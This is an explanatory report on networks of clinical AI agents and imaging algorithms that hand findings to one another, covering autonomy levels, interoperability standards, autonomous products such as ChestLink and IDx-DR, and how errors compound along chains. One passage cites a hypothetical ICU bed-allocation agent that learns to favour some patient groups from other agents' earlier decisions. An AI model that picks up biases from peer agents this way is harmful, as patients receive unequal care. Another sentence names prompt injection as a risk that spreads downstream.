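# Networks of clinical AI agents that pass examinations to one another: safety and reliability

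## What are clinical AI agents, and how do they pass examinations to one another?

A clinical AI agent is software that pursues a clinical goal over several steps and chooses actions along the way, such as ordering a test or sending a case onward. Hospitals also use narrow algorithms, which are simpler programs trained for one fixed task, such as detecting a fracture on an X-ray. Programs of either kind form a network when the output of one becomes an input of another. Each transfer, called a hand-off, passes on an examination (an imaging study, laboratory panel or other test result, with its patient and technical data) or a conclusion about one. Programs that handle a case earlier are upstream of those that handle it later, which are downstream.

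### Algorithms, agents and orchestrators

Definitions of an agent agree on the main features but are less clear about others. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) defines an agent as software that plans towards a goal, uses tools, and adjusts its actions to intermediate results. Memory may help, but not every agent has it. The definition does not include human oversight, which Ardic treats as a safeguard needed for deployment. The word "agent" therefore doesn't indicate whether a doctor signs off on what the software does.

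In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 682 articles and kept 223, using a strict rule for what counts as an agent. A system had to have at least one of four properties: a loop in which intermediate outputs influence later steps, calls to outside tools or databases, a memory of the task so far, or several modules that delegate work to one another. They excluded systems that make a single prediction or answer a single question, so a fracture detector on its own would not count, nor would a chatbot that answers one medical question. But the delegation criterion is broad. Xu and colleagues judged the design of the whole system and not the ability of the model inside it, so a group of narrow algorithms that share out work could qualify as an agent even if none of them plans anything.

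Most recent agents are built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of model that powers chatbots. In *Agentic Systems in Radiology*, Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues (2025) describe how these agents work in a cycle. The model receives an observation, reasons about it, takes an action such as querying the patient's record or calling a program that outlines a tumour, and receives the result as its next observation. It stops when it reaches the goal, hits a critical error or uses up its allotted resources. They contrast this with a workflow, in which developers set the steps in advance and leave the model a few limited choices. Real systems often mix the two. Bluethgen and colleagues recommend a workflow wherever the steps are known, which they think is true of many tasks in radiology.

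An orchestrator is the program that decides which algorithm or agent receives a case next. It may be a plain set of rules or an LLM. *AI Workflow for Imaging (AIW-I)* (2020) describes this job. It comes from Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an international body that specifies how hospital systems should combine existing data standards. In AIW-I, a Task Requestor, which might be the scanner or the image archive, asks for an analysis. The orchestrator, called the Task Manager, assigns it to a Task Performer, which collects the images, gets the analysis done and stores the result. IHE expects the Task Manager to hold information on what each model can and cannot process.

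Task Performers can also create tasks of their own. A request to run every suitable analysis on a study might go to a program that selects tumour detection, heart segmentation and a search for cracked ribs, waits for all of them to finish, and merges the results. IHE warns hospitals that install such a program to also install the programs it assigns work to.

### Chains, panels and shared records

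In a fixed chain, developers set the order of the programs in advance. Leiner, Bennink and colleagues (2021), in *Bringing AI to the clinic*, describe a platform of this type at the university hospital in Utrecht. Their paper is a blueprint, not a study of patient outcomes. One sequence combines an algorithm that finds white matter lesions on a brain MRI with another that divides the brain into anatomical regions. Together they measure the amount of disease in each region, which neither could do alone. An error in either algorithm can make this measurement wrong. For example, a correctly detected lesion will be counted in the wrong region if the second algorithm misplaces the boundary.

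In a panel, agents discuss a case. Xu and colleagues cite systems in which virtual clinicians simulate a meeting of specialists. They also cite CARE-AD, in which several specialised agents read years of clinical notes for signs of Alzheimer's disease before the system combines their findings into a risk estimate. A panel can be flat, with every agent addressing every other, or it can have a supervising agent that assigns the work. Much of what the agents send each other is free text, which makes a panel flexible but makes its hand-offs hard to check by machine.

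Independent models can affect one another through the patient record, without exchanging messages. One program writes a result into the record, and another later takes the record as input. A hospital may not realise it has such a network, because nobody designed the programs to work together. *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care* (Athni, 2026) describes a hypothetical program for allocating intensive care beds that begins to favour certain groups of patients after learning the pattern from other agents' earlier decisions.

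There is little evidence from routine care for any kind of agent. Xu and colleagues found that research was concentrated in benchmarks and controlled evaluations. Seven months later, Ardic still found relatively few prospective studies, which follow a system over time in ordinary clinical practice.

### Where approval of each case ends

The harm a wrong hand-off can do depends partly on how far the network may act without a person approving the particular case. This is called its autonomy level, and Liu and Liu (2026) propose five such levels in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The illustrative examples in the table apply their terms to imaging.

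| Level | Liu and Liu's term | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Software finds a patient's earlier X-rays and displays them beside the new one |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Software marks a possible fracture and suggests a CT scan |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Software prepares the CT order, and a doctor checks it for this patient and releases it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Software orders the CT scan whenever preset conditions hold, and nobody approves the individual order |
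| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Software runs the follow-up of a lung nodule over months, changing the timing and type of scan as results arrive |

The step from A2 to A3, which Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary, matters most. At A2, a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for the specific case before the order goes out. At A3, the hospital has agreed in advance to a class of actions, and the software carries out each one without further authorisation. Beyond this boundary, a wrong label can lead to an action on a patient before anyone could notice the mistake.

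Liu and Liu assign a level to each pair of a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a product. The same fracture detector can be at A1 when it marks an image for a radiologist and at A3 when its mark automatically moves a patient up a queue. In a network, this means a hospital can cross the delegation boundary by connecting a purely advisory detector to a second program that acts on its output, without changing the detector's code.

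The scale is a proposal based on argument. Liu and Liu ask for independent tests of whether different people would classify the same system in the same way. They do not present the higher levels as a goal, since A1 or A2 may remain the right choice. Other scales number the steps differently, so a level number means little without the name of its scale. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026), software that annotates X-rays is at L1, and software that makes recommendations for a clinician to approve is at L2, which is roughly Liu and Liu's A1.

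### One X-ray in the emergency department

Athni describes a hypothetical network in the emergency department of a trauma centre. Agent A screens X-rays for long-bone fractures and classifies them by type. Its output goes simultaneously to Agent B, which prioritises patient rooms, and Agent C, which assists with triage and resource allocation. Agent A does one fixed task, so by the definitions above it is a narrow algorithm. Athni infers the risks by analogy with Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents posted and replied to one another, rather than from hospital data. The scenario also starts at Agent A, leaving out the steps a real X-ray goes through before it reaches a fracture detector.

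The scanner produces a file that contains the pixels and a header. The header can hold the patient's identity, age and sex, the body part, the side of the body and the machine settings. This file goes to the image archive. A separate short message notifies the hospital information system that the examination is complete but, as Leiner and colleagues point out, it doesn't include details of how the scanner acquired the images.

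Routing software acts on the notice. In IHE's design, the request it handles contains a code for the desired analysis. It can also include the patient's age and sex, the body region, the urgency, the reason for the examination, and references to the stored images. The chosen algorithm fetches the images afterwards, because the request does not contain them.

Routing therefore depends on text, some of which a person typed. In Utrecht, one algorithm that measures brain volume runs only if the header gives the modality as MR, the body part as BRAIN, an age of at least 18, and a series description containing "3D" and "T1". If a technologist leaves out either term, the algorithm does not run, however good the images are. The reason for the examination is also easily lost, because a hospital can set routing software to start as soon as images arrive. IHE asks whether software should look for a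 collapsed lung on a chest X-ray without information on whether the patient has symptoms.

Next, software checks the quality of the examination. Sconfienza (2026), in *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, writes that the software can catch movement during the scan, missing anatomy or the wrong protocol. With good header data, it can also catch the wrong patient or the wrong side. Sconfienza warns that header data are often incomplete when the examination took place in an emergency, as in Athni's scenario. The check may pass on only a yes or a no, in which case the detector will process a barely acceptable image in the same way as a perfect one.

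The fracture detector converts the X-ray's pixels into a label such as "simple fracture", perhaps with a confidence score and an outline of the suspicious area. This step discards more information than any other. A radiologist can still open the X-ray in the archive, but the later programs in Athni's scenario work from the detector's output.

How much of that output reaches the recipient depends on the message that carries it. IHE specifies a message for reordering the list of images that radiologists have waiting to read. It contains the finding and a flag for how abnormal it is. By default it omits locations, outlined regions, maps and references to the images, because sorting a list does not require them. That is reasonable for a reading list, since the radiologist will open the images anyway. But a program that allocates rooms will not open them, and if the message sent to it omitted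 the same details, anyone downstream would have nothing to check the finding against.

Agents B and C receive the label at the same moment. If the detector has called a complex fracture simple, B may give the patient a lower priority for a room and C may assign fewer resources, each taking the label as accurate. A nurse who sees that the two decisions agree might find this reassuring, although both rely on the same reading of one image. If either agent contains an LLM, it may also write a sentence about the patient into the record, and a later reader will struggle to tell what came from the X-ray and what the model added. Athni's remedy is to have the on-call radiologist review the detector's classification. If the radiologist must confirm it before B or C acts, the room and triage decisions return to something like A2.

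### What the standards guarantee

DICOM, the international standard for medical images, dates from 1985 and covers both the pixels and the header. It lets one manufacturer's archive store and display images from another's scanner, but it cannot ensure that anyone fills in the header correctly, or at all. The message announcing a finished scan usually follows an older standard from HL7, an organisation that writes standards for health data. HL7's newer standard, FHIR, lets programs exchange patient records over ordinary web technology. It defines formats for the order, the link between a scan and an episode of care, and the report with its coded findings. Sconfienza cautions that two hospitals that both use FHIR can still fail to understand each other's data, because they must separately agree on vocabulary and on how to identify patients.

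The IHE profiles build on these standards. AIW-I manages the tasks. It prevents an algorithm from claiming a task that another has already taken, and it records which algorithm did the work and where the result is. IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022) stores findings as coded DICOM reports that other software can read. It gives negative findings their own code, so that "no fracture found" is distinct from a missing result.

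AIR has several gaps. IHE's committee recorded "Don't know" as its answer to how an algorithm should encode its confidence in a result, because research was still under way. The results do not include whether a regulator has approved the algorithm, or for what use. Hospitals must decide for themselves whether a clinician has to accept a result before it goes further. An analysis that failed or never started may leave no result. Its status belongs in the task record, which systems do not usually keep for long. AIR covers only the reading of images. Applying the results to other clinical processes is outside its scope, as is sending them to the patient record for use outside radiology. AIR therefore does not standardise the hand-off at the centre of Athni's scenario, from the detector to rooms and triage.

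IHE has since added a profile for recording assessments of AI results, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025). *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) fits it into a single reporting workflow with the other two profiles. IHE issued all three profiles for trial implementation, so their details may change. Uptake has also been slow. When IHE Europe set up a task force to work on the missing pieces, the vendor contextflow, in *AI Interest Group for Imaging (AIGI) Task Force*, noted "very few implementations" of AIW-I and AIR in current products.

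Agents built on LLMs can use newer, general-purpose protocols. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent discover and use tools while it is running, and Agent-to-Agent lets agents delegate tasks to one another. In 2025, Bluethgen and colleagues considered both promising but still early and fragmented.

Even if every product supports the right standard, the pipeline can fail because one vendor implemented only part of the standard or two vendors configured it differently. Sconfienza calls this problem "standards-compliant but functionally broken", basing the account on a targeted reading of the literature and expert experience, and gives no failure rate. The suggested remedy is to test the connected pipeline from end to end.

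### How often is the label right?

A message can arrive intact and still contain a wrong label, and three measures describe how often that happens. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that an algorithm flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease. This is often the most important measure for a downstream program, because the program receives only the flag.

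Take an invented detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and give it two different batches of 1,000 X-rays.

| Fractures in the batch | Fractures flagged | Fractures missed | Healthy cases flagged | Healthy cases cleared | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 40 | 760 | 180 / 220 = 82% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 49 | 931 | 18 / 67 = 27% |

The detector is the same in both rows, but a flag is right about four times in five in the first batch and about one time in four in the second, because the second batch has fewer fractures. Small changes in specificity also have a large effect when disease is rare, which is Sconfienza's concern about screening programmes. If specificity in the second batch fell from 95% to 90%, false alarms would double from 49 to 98 and the positive predictive value would drop to about 16%.

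Hand-offs make this worse because upstream software determines which cases the detector receives. If a hospital changes its routing rules to send the detector every limb X-ray instead of only those with suspected fractures, the meaning of a flag changes for Agents B and C, but the label stays the same. Sending sensitivity and specificity with the label would help only a little because, as IHE notes, they describe the algorithm's overall performance, not the strength of any one result. When several programs run in sequence, their errors also combine, and the outcome depends on whether they tend to fail on the same patients.

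A network like Athni's raises four problems. Robustness is whether it still gives the right result when an image is poor, a header is wrong, the scanner is new or an upstream program has made a mistake. Security concerns deliberate interference, such as prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text or image content as an instruction. The effect may then spread to every agent downstream. Verifiability is whether anyone can establish, both before the hospital relies on the network and while it is in use, that the whole network works as intended, not just each part. The fourth problem is understanding how the network reached a result. If the patient with the complex fracture waits too long, someone will have to find out whether the fault lay in the image, the header, the label or what B and C did with the label, and by then the record may contain only the label.

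## How much of this is already in use?

Athni's emergency department is hypothetical, and hospitals that run anything like it are hard to find. News about autonomous or agentic AI in hospitals is usually about simpler systems. Some products answer a single narrow question without a doctor, such as whether a chest X-ray is normal. Other systems are agents, but they mostly book appointments, summarise records and draft documents. The evidence on the single-question products is fairly good, but it covers only products working alone, not cases where another program acts on their answers.

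### Retinal screening without an eye specialist

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes that can cause blindness. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets an ordinary primary care clinic screen for it. Staff take four photographs of the patient's retinas, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists two more retinal systems with FDA clearance, EyeArt and Aeye-DS.

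The authorisation rested partly on a prospective trial, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's answers with a specialist centre's reading of more detailed images. The full comparison was possible for 819 people, and the software detected 173 of the 198 among them who had more than mild disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%.

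The software gave 581 of the 819 people a negative result, so in ordinary use they would have gone home without a specialist looking at their eyes. Twenty-five of them had the disease. The trial recruited extra patients likely to have it, so the proportions would be different in an ordinary clinic. Another 33 people got no answer because their photographs were too poor, and ten of those had the disease. The software looks for only one condition, and it gave a negative result to six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

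IDx-DR is a small chain of algorithms. One checks the photographs and shows the operator whether to retake them. Others detect particular kinds of damage, such as tiny haemorrhages, and a further algorithm combines their outputs into a single answer. One company built the whole chain and froze it before the trial, and Abràmoff and colleagues tested it end to end by measuring the final result. A hospital that connects products from several companies can't assume that anyone has tested the combination this way.

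### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, looks for chest X-rays that show no abnormalities. When its confidence is high enough, it finalizes a normal report without a radiologist reading the image. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. ChestLink holds a European certificate for this use in Class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's risk classes for medical devices.

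*Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) tested ChestLink on X-rays from primary care in Oulu, Finland. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues) used X-rays from four Danish hospitals. A larger British study was presented at a conference, and the radiology news site AuntMinnie summarised it in *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. All three studies ran the software on X-rays that clinicians had already reported, so no patient's care depended on it.

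| Study | X-rays | Sensitivity | Share of normal X-rays cleared | Share of all X-rays cleared | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oulu | 9,579 | 99.8% | 36.4% | 17.7% | 9 |
| Denmark | 1,529 | 99.1% | 28.0% | 7.8% | 10, one of them critical |
| Birmingham | 82,761 | not given | 26.5% | about 12% | 15 judged clinically significant |

The effect on workload depends on the share of all X-rays that ChestLink can clear, which is by far the smaller of the two figures. In the Danish sample, 72% of the X-rays were abnormal, which left little for ChestLink to clear. The share was 11.6% among outpatients (RSNA, 2023).

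The number of misses depends heavily on what counts as normal. In Oulu, ChestLink cleared 156 X-rays on which the original radiologist had reported something abnormal. Two radiologists reviewed these and judged 147 of the findings insignificant, including healed rib fractures and slight thickening of the lung's lining. That left nine misses, or about 0.5% of the X-rays cleared. Counting all 156 as misses would have made the rate about 9%. One of the five authors worked for Oxipit, but the reclassification is reasonable for primary care, where the doctor mainly wants to rule out treatable disease. It would be less reasonable if a second program used the "normal" report for another purpose, such as estimating the risk of osteoporosis, where a healed rib fracture could matter.

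In Denmark, the radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% against the same expert standard, compared with ChestLink's 99.1%. The comparison somewhat overstates ChestLink's advantage. ChestLink reached its figure by leaving many X-rays uncleared, including 309 of the 429 normal ones, and a radiologist writing for a colleague may leave out findings that seem trivial. The gap was smaller for critical abnormalities, which ChestLink missed in one of 617 patients and the radiologists' reports missed in 39 of 597.

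Some clinics use ChestLink. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*, a clinic in Kaunas that performs 110,000 chest examinations a year installed it for preventive check-ups. Other buyers have chosen less autonomy. AuntMinnieEurope's *German Medical Institute selects Oxipit for chest x-ray AI* describes a hospital in Cyprus that compared three vendors and picked Oxipit for triage and pre-filled reports. The imaging company Sectra has since bought Oxipit, and Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* recommends full autonomy to sites that already run the semi-autonomous version.

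### What the radiology societies asked for in 2020

In 2020 the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA not to create a route to approval for autonomous AI in radiology yet. They made the request in a joint letter responding to an FDA workshop that February (RAPS, 2020). According to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, the societies counted software that identifies normal examinations as autonomous, so the request covered products like ChestLink.

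They worried mainly that algorithms often do badly on patients and scanners unlike those in their training data, and that nobody could reliably check whether performance held up over time. They also wanted any replacement for a radiologist to use the clinical context and detect secondary findings. They asked the FDA to wait until existing algorithms were in wider use and had a documented record of safe use under supervision.

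The societies were open to some autonomy and suggested starting with software that looks for undiagnosed chronic disease, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, in scans done for other reasons. The software would send its findings to the care team through the electronic record. Radiologists often notice and report these conditions, but the findings get overlooked. The proposal seems cautious because radiologists would still read the scans, but it would put unreviewed findings into a record that other programs may read.

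Since then Europe has gone further than the United States. Besides ChestLink, a system from the Berlin company Vara received a Class IIb certificate in September 2026 to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The certificate covers only organised screening, and at least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that the company's headline study tested a different way of using the system.

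Recent FDA decisions on radiology software have been more limited. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the agency cleared software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, as a detection aid and not an autonomous reader. The FDA has also given two products "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its work with a developer but does not authorise a product for sale. One is Aidoc's software for preliminary chest X-ray reports (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*), and the other is a Harrison.ai product that drafts radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

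### The dispute over autonomous chest X-ray reading

*Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, by Carey, reports both sides of a debate on that question between two University of Pennsylvania chest radiologists at RSNA's 2025 meeting. One of them, Saurabh Jha, argued that a chest X-ray is a data point, not a diagnosis. In his view, radiologists needn't recheck every X-ray, just as pathologists don't recheck every automated white blood cell count. For portable chest X-rays, he would have the software report only the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs hold more or less air than before, and whether a lung has collapsed.

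Warren Gefter replied that current models are not accurate or comprehensive enough to interpret chest X-rays alone. Some produce reports that mention things that cannot be there, such as a hip prosthesis on a chest X-ray, or refer to earlier scans that don't exist. Gefter also said that autonomous use would need continuous, real-time detection of falling performance, for which no adequate method exists. But Gefter accepted that AI does well at identifying normal X-rays, and at tuberculosis screening where radiologists are scarce. So the two disagree less about a product like ChestLink than about software that interprets every X-ray it receives.

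The case for letting AI report X-rays without a radiologist is partly about staffing. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite a 30% shortfall of radiologists in the UK and an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. They think the technology could help in the short term, although UK rules currently prohibit it because a human must sign off each report. Their objections are mostly about how the algorithm would fit into patient care. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and an automatic report may not take the symptoms into account. Once radiologists stop reading the X-rays that the algorithm clears, the hospital also loses the routine disagreements between the two that would show the algorithm was failing. Nash and colleagues suggest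 that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays.

It is also unclear how much time autonomy would save over the alternatives. Eun Kyoung Hong, who judged the debate, described a prospective trial of nearly 12,000 chest X-rays in which AI drafts cut reading time from about 189 seconds to 160, or 15%, with a radiologist still responsible for every report. ChestLink would remove roughly 8% to 18% of X-rays, and these are probably among the quickest to read. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but a hospital with enough radiologists might save as much time with AI drafts as with autonomy. The argument for autonomy is stronger where X-rays wait weeks for any reader.

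### Agents in Finland, Portugal and American hospitals

The deployments that people most often describe as agentic do a different kind of work. At a Royal College of Radiologists conference, Rowland Illing, chief medical officer at Amazon Web Services, said that agentic AI was already running "at national scale". The two examples in AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR* are more modest. In Finland, several counties use BeeHealthy, a platform that identifies patients, schedules appointments and handles consent without a human at any step. None of these tasks is a clinical decision, though a mistake about identity or consent could still harm someone.

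In Portugal, a system called UpHill has triaged more than 40,000 people who called the national health hotline. Deciding how urgently someone needs care is a clinical decision, but nurses review UpHill's decisions for mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope doesn't report how often the nurses disagree with the agent. The system's autonomy level depends on whether they check each decision before the patient acts on it, which the article also doesn't specify. Neither example involves one agent acting on another's clinical decision.

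The hospital agents that Scale AI launched in November 2026 act less independently. They cover scheduling, guidance on orders, summaries of medical records, investigation of safety incidents, and checks on documentation. Cross (2026), in *Scale AI Launches Five On-Premises Hospital AI Agents*, reports that all five prepare work for a person to review. The records company Epic launched a similar product in February, which listens to a consultation, drafts the note and can propose orders for the clinician to confirm. Even with this review, a clinician may approve a summary without noticing an omission, and the incomplete summary may then become input for the next program.

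Hospitals may soon assemble such combinations of agents themselves. Epic plans an "Agent Factory" for 2027 that would let hospitals build agents without writing code. Whether those agents exchange clinical decisions will depend on how each hospital connects them.

A Microsoft system for tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists plan a patient's cancer treatment, comes closest to a clinical network. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from Northwestern University, describes how the system coordinates separate agents for radiology, pathology and clinical data, and flags conflicts between their material. In experiments at Stanford, it cut preparation from hours to minutes. Clinical findings pass through several agents, so an early error could reach the meeting in a tidy summary, though the doctors still decide on the treatment.

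### How mature is the evidence?

None of these examples is a network in which agents pass clinical decisions to one another and act on them without a person involved. The research literature is not much further along. In the November 2026 review, Ardic describes the evidence on clinical agents as mostly technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks. In one of the best-known results, Google's AMIE beat primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures of diagnostic conversation, but *Beyond autonomy* notes that this was in text chats with no real patients.

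Research on single algorithms is more advanced, but its reviewers can be too generous. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, found 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays without a radiologist. Only two of the studies were prospective, and the reviewers rated five of the 11 as having a high risk of bias. They still concluded that the technology is ready for clinical practice.

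Much of their confidence comes from a prospective study in Moscow, which Vasilev also led. The software sorted 54.8% of 575,549 preventive examinations as normal, and the review reports a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 100%. But a specificity of 100% means that every examination the software did not clear was abnormal. About 45% of people attending preventive check-ups would then have had abnormal results, while the same review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The study shows that sorting on this scale is feasible, but its accuracy figures are hard to believe. By contrast, the software in an Indian study in the review sorted 99.8% of about a million X-rays as normal and, by the reviewers' calculation, missed a third of the abnormal ones.

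Laboratory testing can also overstate how well software will work in a clinic. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% in the primary care trial, while an almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. That means it missed about 13 in every 100 diseased patients in the trial, compared with 3 in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter comparison, photographs taken by clinic staff with four hours' training, and a less selective sample of patients.

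## Do errors grow or shrink along a chain of algorithms?

When nobody has tested a chain of algorithms end to end, the simplest way to estimate its accuracy is to multiply the accuracies of its steps. This assumes that the steps fail independently and that the result is right only if every step is. A chain of n steps, each right with probability p, is then right with probability pⁿ. If each step is right 95% of the time, a chain of five steps is right about 77% of the time, and a chain of ten about 60%.

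Real chains depart from this formula, and some do better than it predicts. If all five steps failed on the same 5% of cases, the chain would be right 95% of the time. If no two steps failed on the same case, it would be right 75% of the time, so the formula's 77% is close to the worst possible result. A second failure on the same case does no extra harm here, because the case is already wrong. But overlapping failures do a lot of harm when a hospital relies on one step to catch another's mistakes.

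The formula also assumes that no step ever repairs an earlier mistake. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical model with no patient data, drops this assumption. Let g be the probability that a step makes an error of its own, ρ the probability that it catches an error in its input, and m the probability that its input is wrong. Its output is then wrong with probability

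g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ)m

If each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error (g = 5%) and no step corrects inherited errors, a long enough chain is almost always wrong. If each step corrects half of the errors it inherits, the error rate levels off at 9.5%, and a five-step chain is right about 91% of the time. If each step corrects only a fifth of them, the rate levels off at 21%.

In all of these figures, "wrong" covers both missed disease and false alarms. The two need to be counted separately because the same connection can reduce one and increase the other.

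### Two fracture detectors in a row

In an invented set of 10,000 X-rays, 1,000 show a fracture. Algorithm A has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 950 of the X-rays with a fracture and 900 of the 9,000 without one. Only these 1,850 X-rays go on to Algorithm B, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The chain reports a fracture if both algorithms flag the X-ray.

If the two algorithms err independently, B confirms 855 of the 950 fractures and rejects 810 of the 900 false alarms. The chain's sensitivity is 85.5%, lower than either algorithm's alone, but its positive predictive value is 90.5%, compared with 51.4% for A's flags. Adding B reduces false alarms from 900 to 90 but increases missed fractures from 50 to 145.

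However, B's errors are probably not independent of A's. A's false alarms are X-rays that appear to show a fracture, perhaps because of an old injury or a child's growth plate, and B may misclassify them too. If B clears only 60% of them, 360 false alarms remain and the positive predictive value falls to 70.4%.

The hospital could instead have both algorithms read every X-ray and act if either one flags it. If their errors were independent, only five fractures would get past both, for a sensitivity of 99.5%. Specificity would drop to 81%, producing 1,710 false alarms.

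| Arrangement | Fractures found | Fractures missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 950 | 50 | 900 | 95% | 90% | 51.4% |
| B checks A's flags, independent errors | 855 | 145 | 90 | 85.5% | 99% | 90.5% |
| B checks A's flags but clears only 60% of the false alarms | 855 | 145 | 360 | 85.5% | 96% | 70.4% |
| Either flag is enough, independent errors | 995 | 5 | 1,710 | 99.5% | 81% | 36.8% |

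*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the usual names for these rules: "believe the negative" when both tests must be positive, and "believe the positive" when one is enough. The choice of rule determines which kind of mistake grows. A hospital can probably tolerate false alarms if a flag only leads to a second look, but misses matter more if patients without a flag are sent home. A hospital can switch rules by editing its routing software, without changing either algorithm.

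B's published accuracy would not reveal the problem in the third row. B could clear 60% of A's false alarms and 93% of the healthy X-rays that A had cleared, and its specificity over all 9,000 would still be 90%. Statisticians call this conditional dependence. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among patients the first one flagged and less sensitive among those it cleared. A hospital therefore needs to know how B performs on A's output, but manufacturers typically don't report dependence between tests, and researchers commonly assume there is none, according to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*.

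### Two commercial detectors on the same X-rays

The assumption fails badly for two commercial fracture detectors. Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection*, ran BoneView and RBfracture on the same 998 emergency X-rays from Finland, after the patients' care was over. Two specialists agreed that 413 showed a fracture or dislocation and 585 did not. BoneView missed 44 of the injuries and raised 67 false alarms, while RBfracture missed 53 and raised 63.

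Huhtanen and colleagues also report the accuracy of a rule that flags a case if either algorithm does, so we can calculate how often both algorithms were wrong on the same case.

| | If errors were independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries that both missed | about 6 | 33 |
| Uninjured X-rays that both flagged | about 7 | 33 |
| Sensitivity if either flag is enough | 98.6% | 92.0% |
| Sensitivity if both must flag | 77.9% | 84.5% |
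| Positive predictive value if both must flag | 97.8% | 91.4% |

RBfracture has a specificity of 89%, but it would have cleared only 34 of BoneView's 67 false alarms, about half rather than the invented 60%. Adding RBfracture under the either-flag rule would find 11 of the 44 injuries that BoneView missed, but it would also raise 30 more false alarms. The overlap in their errors helps only when both algorithms must flag. Sensitivity is then higher than independence predicts, because the two algorithms miss many of the same injuries.

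The two algorithms missed many of the same injuries partly because some injuries are hard to see. BoneView missed 28% of the injuries that the specialists called subtle and RBfracture missed 36%, while each missed only 5% of the obvious ones. But if the algorithms had erred independently within each group, they would have shared about 11 misses, not 33. They must have something else in common, such as similar training images or a weakness in detecting particular injuries.

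The shared false alarms are harder to interpret because Huhtanen and colleagues did not recheck the algorithms' false alarms for mistakes by the specialists, and such mistakes are more likely when both algorithms flag the same X-ray. They also chose the X-rays to include many injuries, so the predictive values would be lower in an ordinary emergency department.

### The second algorithm sees different patients

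Filtering changes the downstream algorithm's task even if nobody changes its code. In the invented example, fractures make up 10% of the X-rays that reach A and 51% of those that reach B. The higher share of fractures alone makes B's flags much more likely to be correct. But A has removed the healthy X-rays that were easy to classify, so the healthy ones that reach B are no longer typical.

*Artificial intelligence-enabled fully automated detection of cardiac amyloidosis using electrocardiograms and echocardiograms* (Goto, Mahara and colleagues, 2021) simulated a chain of two models on the records of 18,333 patients at two American hospital groups. The chain is meant to detect cardiac amyloidosis, a rare disease in which misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle. The first model reads the electrocardiogram (ECG), which is a cheap and common test. If it classifies the ECG as suspicious,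 the second model reads the ultrasound video of the heart.

Goto and colleagues estimated that about 0.6% of the patients had the disease. Used on everyone, the ultrasound model had a sensitivity of 67% and a positive predictive value of about 33%. When the ECG model screened patients first, the predictive value rose to 77% at one hospital group and 74% at the other, but sensitivity fell to 48% and 35%. Among the 11,541 patients at the first hospital group, roughly 69 would have the disease, and the chain would find about 33 of them, compared with 46 for the ultrasound model alone. At a similar predictive value, however, the chain was more sensitive than the ultrasound model alone, whose sensitivity dropped to 12% when it was made strict enough to reach a predictive value of 75%.

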